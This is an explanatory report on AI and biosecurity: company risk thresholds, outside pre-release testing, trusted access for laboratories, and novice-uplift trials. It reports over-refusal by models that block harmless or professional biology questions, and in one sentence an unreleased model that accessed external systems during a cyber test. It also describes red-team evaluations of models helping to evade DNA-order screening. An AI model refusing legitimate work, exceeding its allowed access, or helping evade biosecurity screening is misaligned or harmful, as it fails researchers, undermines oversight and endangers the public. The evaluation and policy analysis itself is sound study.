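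The researchers compare this to how governments already handle medical records, which scientists may study under certain conditions. They want to restrict only "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax, *Scientists*, 2026). One of them, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

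Some developers already choose to leave virus data out of training. Pannu worries that this does little good if the data stay public, because someone else can train the finished model on the missing data. She also said that no expert-backed framework identified which datasets pose a real risk, so each developer was guessing for itself. Shared levels would replace those guesses with a common standard, which the partnerships could use too.

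The plan would not affect the fuel enzyme, whose measurements would presumably stay at the lowest level. It could make a large difference to a Livermore project on how mutations help a virus escape antibodies. DOE's sample terms delay the safety review until release. If DOE adopted the levels, Livermore would have to classify the measurements first and apply the matching controls even while the company was training its model. DOE could add this requirement to its data agreements without waiting for Congress.

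The levels have drawbacks. Data already in public databases would remain there, so the benefit would grow only as new experiments made the old data less important. Classifying data also takes judgement, and a cautious official could restrict too much. The researchers warn that the rules must not shut out scientists from poorer institutions or countries, and they want governments to revisit the restrictions as models improve.

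So far Congress has shown more interest in making biological data easier for AI to use. A Senate bill described by the Congressional Research Service would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define what makes a biological dataset ready for training. The same standards could include a field for how sensitive a dataset is, and adding it now would take less work than relabeling the data later.

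## What checks do the AI companies apply before giving a laboratory access?

AI companies run their own review, which starts earlier than the government's. Federal reviewers look at an experiment once a scientist proposes to create or modify an organism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first judge how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm, then decide who may use it with fewer restrictions. The Livermore team that wants to test escape variants of a virus might therefore need a federal agency's approval for the experiment and a company's approval for the software. The companies wrote the rules for their review and earn money from the customers they approve.

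### How a company decides that a model is dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give a novice (anyone with basic relevant technical training) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the definition, which compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Without that fixed date, a model could look harmless because rival chatbots already gave the same help. The next level, "Critical", is for a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a threat without human intervention.

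OpenAI first applied the High level to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution. It acknowledged in its safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A High rating therefore means that OpenAI is not confident enough to release a model without extra safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the model can help someone make a weapon.

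OpenAI relies heavily on written tests. For one of them, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, introduced errors and described the failed results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved about 53 per cent of the problems, against 44 per cent for the general model GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did much worse on a design test. When it had to pick out the one protein in five that would bind to a target, without knowing how many would, it succeeded about 3 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent at which OpenAI would start to be concerned.

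The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October 2026 and scored above the High threshold on three of four tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It scored 85 per cent on a test of knowledge relevant to biological threats, where the threshold was 80. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, a cautious method that assumes the model knows whatever it declines to say. OpenAI warns that these tests measure particular skills and do not fully examine a model's ability to cause harm.

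Some newer tests are closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's latest general model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow, including changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms. The test is still exploratory, but it gives better evidence than a quiz would of what a model might do in one of DOE's automated laboratories.

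Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. The upper one, CB-2, which Anthropic revised on 26 May 2026, concerns help for experts who want to make new ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 the protections for the lower threshold but judged that the model did not cross the upper one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic has promised to keep at least these protections whatever its competitors do. They include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on access, and security controls.

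Google DeepMind sets a "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a lower alert threshold as an early warning. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and that the company added safeguards as a precaution. That assessment predates Gemini 4.

OpenAI may soon change its levels. In August it said it was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In October it still used the existing levels for GPT-Rosalind-6.

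Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must protect a model rated High in biology with security controls, and must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. The company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether those safeguards are good enough, as it did for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. These reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model, whereas the equivalent federal committee at a laboratory cannot include anyone with a conflict of interest in the research.

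### What outside testers do before release

Outside testers check these judgements by examining models before release. Two of these testers are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In late 2024 the two bodies (the American one was then called the US AI Safety Institute) jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They measured the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development and compared them with those of earlier models. Neither body can block a release by itself. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the US government early access to their most powerful models, but compliance is voluntary.

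OpenAI names both bodies and Los Alamos among the experts it has worked with on biosecurity, but doesn't say what they tested on GPT-Rosalind. SecureBio, a non-government, non-profit tester, has published more about its testing process. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, says it got access to OpenAI's newest general model on 26 October. It sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI had four days to act on that report before it released the model on 17 November, about three weeks after SecureBio got access.

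SecureBio tested several versions of the same model: one with all the normal safeguards, one without the separate filters that check requests and answers, and one with no biological safeguards at all. Comparing them showed how much each layer of protection contributes. It also showed what the model knows, which is hard to tell when it refuses to answer. On a virology test the model scored about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts.

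SecureBio checked whether the model would help someone get a dangerous DNA order past a supplier's screening. An early version without the separate filters refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so this weakness would not have affected ordinary users while the filters worked.

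It could have affected laboratories, though. SecureBio points out that companies may disable the filters for trusted users, which makes the model's own refusals matter more. In June, OpenAI had already released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model writes them.

### What refusals cost scientists

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how well safeguards stop criminals and how much they also obstruct legitimate researchers such as virologists. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions. Of these, 249 concern a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research that vetted scientists may need to discuss. A public model should refuse both groups of questions. Every model should answer the other 144, which are harmless even though some sound alarming.

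Marshall and colleagues put each question to 52 models ten times. The share of risky questions that a model refused ranged from under 6 per cent to 96.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share, but it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 per cent. Its unnecessary refusals were mostly of questions near the boundary between harmless and risky, such as basic questions about risky subjects. Biodefence scientists probably ask such questions every day, though an ordinary biologist might seldom do so.

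When the researchers retested four leading models in July, weeks after the first run, the results for three had changed a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 per cent of the risky questions, up from 45.5 per cent, with almost no change on the harmless ones. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the risky questions fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. The Gemini result suggests that a company can add protection without making its model much less useful. But a laboratory can't rely on a test from May to know what a model will refuse in July. The benchmark also records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether that answer would help anyone in practice.

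Anthropic has had particular trouble with false alarms. When a biology question triggers the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said an August update had cut these switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Users should notice the difference on everyday questions that the old filter caught, such as what a blood test result means. The update helped professional biologists less. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published the same month, said Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, and researchers would have to use the company's Opus models.

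OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. In a TIME article that Vesti.bg republished in Bulgarian as *Твърде опасен за хората?*, James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, said it was frustrating but right that chatbots refuse to answer some questions. The article's example was that many chatbots will not say which mutations make the COVID-19 virus spread more easily. The Livermore team needs to ask a very similar question about mutations that defeat its antibody.

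### How a laboratory applies

Trusted access is the companies' way of serving the Livermore team without relaxing the rules for everyone. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for organisations that want to use its general models for legitimate biology. Organisations that want the specialised models apply separately, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* divides those into two tiers:

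- **Discovery** is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the older 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring.
- **Research** is for frontier biology. It includes the 5.5 model with Research safeguards and the newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6, which the company also calls GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

An organisation that OpenAI approves for Discovery has to go through another review before it can use Research. The published steps for an institution are as follows:

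1. Someone with authority to represent the organisation applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research and the intended use.
2. OpenAI considers whether the applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses the model. For applicants outside government, it also verifies the business and runs compliance checks.
3. If OpenAI approves the application, a verified owner or administrator at the organisation accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation.
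4. The organisation's administrators choose which of its staff can use the model. In large company accounts, GPT-Rosalind-6 stays off by default for the first two weeks.

Government applicants have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, biosafety, public health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI lists Livermore among its government partners, although a contractor runs the laboratory.

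These checks cover the organisation and its purpose, whereas the federal review covers the experiment. A weapons laboratory would have little trouble showing that it is legitimate, vets its staff and controls its computers, because it already does all three. Passing OpenAI's review would therefore be very weak evidence that a particular set of virus variants was wise to build. In its published requirements, OpenAI does not mention the federal attestation or ask whether the laboratory's own committee has looked at the project.

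Anthropic also offers two versions of the same model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public gets Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. In August the company said it was working with the US government to set up access for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants.

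### What the approved scientist gets

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, but differs in what it will answer and who may use it. Infobae reports that on the test of threat-related knowledge, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. When OpenAI did not count refusals as correct, Astra scored 63.3 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent. Since the weights are the same, most of that difference presumably comes from questions that Astra could have answered correctly but refused.

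OpenAI says both generations of GPT-Rosalind refuse requests for help with making biological weapons, even from approved users. The newer model is stricter. The older one, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8 per cent of the questions put to both. OpenAI had trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and relied on access controls as the main safeguard.

It is harder to tell how much the specialised model improves a scientist's work. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 completed 61.3 per cent of a set of tasks contributed by working scientists, against 44.0 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. But in June the company had published a score of 63.4 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on what appears to be the same benchmark. OpenAI probably changed the tasks or the scoring between the two releases. A laboratory deciding whether to upgrade would do better to try both models on its own problems.

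OpenAI also requires a qualified person to review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or a major decision. This adds a check between designing something and making it, but the laboratory does the review itself, and OpenAI has not said how it would know if a laboratory skipped it.

### How a company watches users and ends access

After approving a laboratory, OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, unauthorised users and activity that does not match the approved purpose. It says it uses automated classifiers, patterns in account activity, information from the customer and, where available, specialist reviewers. How much it can see depends on how the customer uses the model. Because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, a dangerous answer could reach a user before anyone at OpenAI looked at it.

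If OpenAI finds a problem, it can ask for information, add monitoring, require the customer to fix its security, narrow the access or withdraw it. Under the contract for the general models, the customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and must have a named person in charge of insider threats. The contract also lets OpenAI suspend access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", to protect the safety or security of its services or its business. OpenAI can do this without a breach by the customer, whereas DOE's sample terms let a national laboratory stop a company's work only after a breach of a rule.

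The contract does not require OpenAI to tell anyone else what it finds. If OpenAI saw a laboratory scientist asking for help with what looked like weapons work, it could close the account without telling the laboratory's funder or the police, though it might well report the case anyway.

Monitoring requires records, which a biodefence laboratory may not want a company to hold. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. It is developing a system to run automated checks on records stored on the customer's own computers, so that Anthropic would not need to keep a copy. At OpenAI, approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically include zero data retention, an option under which the company keeps no record of the exchange. A laboratory would have to arrange that separately, and doing so would make misuse harder to investigate.

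OpenAI provides GPT-Rosalind through its own products and programming interface, unlike the models on the Venado supercomputer, so a laboratory that relies on it can lose access. Export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, until the US government approved its return to a set of American organisations. A laboratory could have lost the model in the middle of an experiment, even though neither it nor Anthropic had done anything to end the access.

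### Rosalind Biodefense and OpenAI's plan

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026, with one track for organisations that build defensive tools and another for government and allied partners. OpenAI had briefed the White House and several agencies first, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. President Trump had postponed an order on government review of powerful models just over a week before the launch, so Buntz described OpenAI as setting its own terms for government access.

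On the first track, OpenAI pays for access to GPT-Rosalind and helps the developers launch their products. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, for example, wants to use the model to develop software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does instead of how closely it resembles known threats. OpenAI's general rules for GPT-Rosalind do not allow customers to put the model inside a product for outside users. Under those rules, Fourth Eon could use it to build and test screening software, but not to run the screening for its customers.

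The three partners named on the government track want different things from the model. Livermore wants better candidates for medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a great deal of defence work, plans to add GPT-Rosalind to a platform that screens mutant enzymes and use the platform for treatments, countermeasures and the study of emerging biological threats. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, will use the model to speed up vaccine development, including for the Ebola outbreak then under way in central Africa, which involved a strain with no licensed vaccine.

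The Applied Physics Laboratory's plan to study threats is probably the hardest of these to supervise, because understanding what a mutation does to a dangerous protein is useful to both defenders and attackers. A company that sees only the questions may struggle to tell which purpose they serve. CEPI's work is easier to defend. It is responding to an outbreak that is already killing people, so the harm of withholding a useful model is much more obvious.

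In June the company followed the launch with OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan with five parts. OpenAI promises to:

- expand trusted access for defenders, including national laboratories;
- help develop countermeasures;
- support early warning systems;
- support diagnostics, preparedness and emergency response, including work on cleaner air and better masks;
- measure the benefits and risks of AI in biology.

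OpenAI also says it will keep the power to narrow or revoke access, continue to support testing by government institutes and outside biosecurity organisations, and publish high-level findings when they do not create information hazards. The plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so it will be hard to judge in a year's time whether OpenAI has kept its promises, except by counting the partners and publications.

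OpenAI's most specific restriction on GPT-Rosalind, given in a footnote, excludes designing, planning, optimising, conducting or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in the 2025 executive order or any later federal framework. This in effect extends the government's definition to work that the government does not fund. A private biotechnology firm that used GPT-Rosalind to plan such an experiment would break OpenAI's rule even though the federal funding ban would not apply.

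But the footnote has the same gaps as the definition, so it may not cover a scientist who designs a virus on a computer with no plan to make it. The footnote also leaves out *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, so the Livermore antibody project could be an approved use. It is unclear whether OpenAI's contracts with laboratories use the plan's wording.

### What the companies keep to themselves

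OpenAI publishes the general principles it uses to judge applicants but not how it weighs them, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether it would choose a small university laboratory with an excellent project over a large company with better security. It also does not publish how many organisations applied, how many it refused and why, or how often it has restricted or withdrawn access for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an earlier form for GPT-Rosalind, organisations that it could not admit might be eligible later. The form does not describe a way to appeal, beyond instructions that may come with the decision. Anthropic's public page on Mythos names the verification programme but does not list its criteria.

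Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed checklist would help a fraudulent applicant prepare, and a list of refused organisations could embarrass honest ones. But OpenAI could publish the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals each year, and the proportion that came from government, companies and universities, without either risk. The federal review body will have to publish an annual report on its recommendations, so readers will be able to see whether it ever says no, which they can't yet do for the companies.

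## What have experiments shown about the misuse risk?

AI companies decide how much to restrict a model partly by judging how much it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Researchers have tested parts of that judgement by giving beginners harmless tasks. In a 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than beginners with only the internet. In a separate study done entirely on computers, AI help more than tripled beginners' accuracy. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held back beginners in the laboratory trial.

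### What Los Alamos announced and what it ran

The partnership between OpenAI and Los Alamos produced one of the earliest laboratory experiments. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience used ChatGPT o1 by typing. This differed from the test OpenAI had announced in July 2024, 17 months before the results were reported, which was to cover GPT-4o's voice and vision and include experts as well as novices.

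Ten volunteers had about three days to complete a harmless stand-in task, making *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The researchers supplied the DNA, chemicals and equipment. Five volunteers, chosen at random, had ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Each volunteer worked separately, under observation, and could try twice.

The laboratory's human-subjects review board approved the study, and the volunteers gave written consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this kind of review even for privately funded uplift studies, where the law may not require it.

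Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research and development programme, along with a fellowship for the lead author. OpenAI supplied access to the models, and two of its staff gave technical help, but all four authors work at Los Alamos. They declared OpenAI's contribution and no other conflicts of interest, but did not mention that their laboratory also runs OpenAI's models for its own scientists, an institutional rather than personal tie to the company.

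### How much ten volunteers can show

On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users completed all three days, compared with one of the five people in the control group, who had only the internet. Most failures came on the second day, when the volunteers had to grow the bacteria and switch on the new gene. After a second attempt, four ChatGPT users and three people in the control group had completed all three days.

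The paper's text and table give different results for the second attempt. The text reports that one more control succeeded, for a total of two, while the table shows two more, for a total of three. The table is probably right, because the text also gives three as the final total.

Chance could easily have produced the gap at the first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference, the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten. In 50 of them, three of the four are in the ChatGPT group, and in another five, all four are. Chance would therefore produce a gap of 3 to 1 or larger in ChatGPT's favour in 55 of 210 cases, or about 26 per cent of the time.

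The final result of 4 to 3 is even weaker evidence. Seven people finished, so one of the two equal-sized groups had to come out ahead, and chance alone would favour the ChatGPT group half the time. With five people in each group, the gap would have had to be at least four to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

One person in each group finished the steps without making a detectable amount of proinsulin. The researchers checked the samples with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weight, and found proinsulin in those of three ChatGPT users and two controls.

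The researchers also helped volunteers who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let them watch more people reach the later stages, but it makes the completion rates a poor guide to what someone could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and say the study was too small for statistical significance. The results are consistent with uplift, as they say, but equally consistent with no uplift.

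### The imaginary red button

While designing the study, the Los Alamos researchers tried something close to the original plan by giving volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech and talk back. Some volunteers disliked its voice or found it interrupted too often, and some struggled to point the camera at their work. Most ended up relying on the text.

This version also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. A trained biologist would ignore that advice, but a beginner might spend an hour looking for the button. The researchers saw this often enough to name it the "red-button" problem. ChatGPT o1 seemed not to have it, although volunteers complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

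Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a company could exploit this weakness by having its models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. That would be a mistake, because it would obstruct biology students while a malicious person could still look for the manufacturer's manual online. Restricting dangerous topics would do less harm to legitimate users.

### Should researchers describe uplift or count it?

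Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power, the ability to detect a real effect reliably, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather researchers record every mistake at every stage, along with how each person used the AI. Researchers could then turn the points where AI helped or misled people into simulated tests. Running these on each new model would be much quicker than recruiting volunteers again.

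This makes a lot of sense. The red button would never have shown up in a table of pass rates, and a company that wants to know why its model helps people needs that kind of detail.

But description alone cannot measure uplift, because a beginner who succeeds with ChatGPT might also have succeeded with a search engine, as three of the five controls did. Random assignment evens out differences between people only in large groups, so studies need more participants. The researchers' own rule of thumb suggests at least 100 people in the AI group for an attacker who would give up after only 1 per cent of failures, but their AI group had five.

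### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

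The participants tried five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made cannot reproduce by itself and is safe to handle. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues had chosen their main measure in advance, which was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Four people with AI did so, against five without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

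| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone enrolled. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. On the core tasks as a whole, the number of people who succeeded differed by only one between the two groups.

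The tasks proved harder than expected, which left the trial too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only about 6 per cent of participants did. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

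Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from all five tasks, and estimated that someone with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. AI users also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. But the researchers decided to do the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

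Over the weeks of the study, participants with access to AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task in which enough people succeeded to test this.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, which has an interest in how risky AI looks. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their plan before the participants began, which would have made it hard to change the main measure unnoticed.

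Participants in Active Site's trial did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt at misuse harder. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and would probably be more motivated than a student paid by the hour.

### Most experts expected AI to help more

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 77 people before the results were known: 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab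 Skill Uplift*.

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 per cent success without AI and 40 per cent with it. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. The superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, though they still expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so this ranking is only suggestive.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. Three months later, after the forecasters had seen the trial results, it was 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

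These forecasts are opinions, and nobody can check them until 2028 is over. But they suggest that a trial of beginners should change the overall risk estimate only a little. Most of the risk the forecasters had in mind evidently did not depend on whether a chatbot could help a student grow cells.

### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks. For at least one task, it supports the view that the 2025 models weren't good enough. Other people had taken the Active Site result as proof that the need for laboratory skill was protecting the public, reasoning that no chatbot can teach manual skill.

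Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined a DNA assembly task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. These choices need only a computer, so AI should have been good at them. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group asking for the right pieces. Only 12 people went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle.

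But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces people used in their final attempt. Only 33 used the right ones, and four of those used the wrong method, leaving 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, which is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56, so the hands-on stage was probably easier than it had looked. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, gave a similar explanation in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

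Better advice could therefore have made a real difference to this task. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group asked for materials. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32 per cent of the group, would have assembled the DNA. The rate in the internet group was 18 per cent. The 32 per cent estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench.

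The effect on the whole sequence would have been smaller. Only 18 per cent of the AI group produced the virus, so at most 18 per cent could have finished all three core tasks, even if everyone had assembled the DNA perfectly. For most participants to have a chance of finishing, AI would also have had to help with the virus task.

### Beginners at a computer

AI helped beginners far more with tasks that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and over 17 per cent with a choice of AI models.

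Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Accuracy of 5 per cent gives odds of 5 to 95, and accuracy of 17 per cent gives odds of 17 to 83, which are about four times higher. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. That is still a big improvement, but the beginners with AI were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time.

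Beginners using AI outscored experts working without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the beginners scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. The comparison may overstate the beginners' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models usually scored higher alone than when beginners used them. On a test of molecular biology, beginners with AI scored 25 per cent, while the best model alone scored 49 per cent. Participants sometimes rejected a model's correct answer or failed to ask for information it could have provided. The exception was a very hard general exam, where beginners with AI outscored every model, but some participants had found its questions online.

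Beginners with AI did no better than the control group on one long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the method. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right information quickly. But this result is weak evidence for that, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions and some models refused to answer.

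About 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards on ordinary models in 2025. However, they were answering test questions and not planning an attack, so the safeguards had not necessarily failed when a model answered.

### Models without the beginner

If beginners limit what a model can do, it makes sense to test the model by itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as AI agents, meaning that they could use software and work through several steps. The three tasks were designing pieces of DNA that would join together, disguising a DNA sequence so that a supplier's screening would miss it, and writing code for a robot that mixes liquids. For comparison, biologists with at least two years' programming experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI.

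Every model outscored the median expert on each task it did not refuse. Models scored between 70 and 100 per cent on designing DNA, where the experts averaged 33 per cent, and between 51 and 100 per cent on the robot code, where the experts averaged 20 per cent. Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow and on which the experts averaged 22 per cent.

The three newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused the screening task every time, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. Other models, including some that anyone can download, did the task and beat the average expert. Refusals therefore protect the public only from people who can't use another model. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the scores, so a model could get 100 per cent on DNA design after refusing more than half of the questions.

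Liu and colleagues also tested the robot code in a real laboratory, using an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini. A person loaded the model's code and passed back any error messages, and the model fixed the errors. The robot then assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts. This was a small test of a standard procedure, but it involved almost none of the hand skills that the Active Site participants had to learn.

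The experts' low scores reflect the test's design as much as their ability, because every task required writing code, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA with a specialised tool. Some experts made programming mistakes unrelated to biology. ABC-Bench is therefore good evidence that models can do these tasks, but weaker evidence that they do them better than an expert working in the usual way.

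### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

All these results bear on the argument that textbook knowledge from a chatbot can't make a beginner dangerous, because misuse also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Tacit knowledge includes manual skills, such as handling liquid without contaminating it, and judgement, such as guessing why an experiment failed. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

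Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher, or weeks without one. They put learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise a common failure, at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure at years. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than officials assume. They also point out that about 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems.

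In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow human cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Biologists often learn this skill from a mentor because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye.

But the same trial also shows that the work remains difficult. About a fifth of the participants never reached the standard for measuring liquids, though that figure includes some who dropped out. Fewer than one in five produced the virus. The iGEM students are also a favorable comparison, because they chose to compete and usually have supervisors and a working laboratory.

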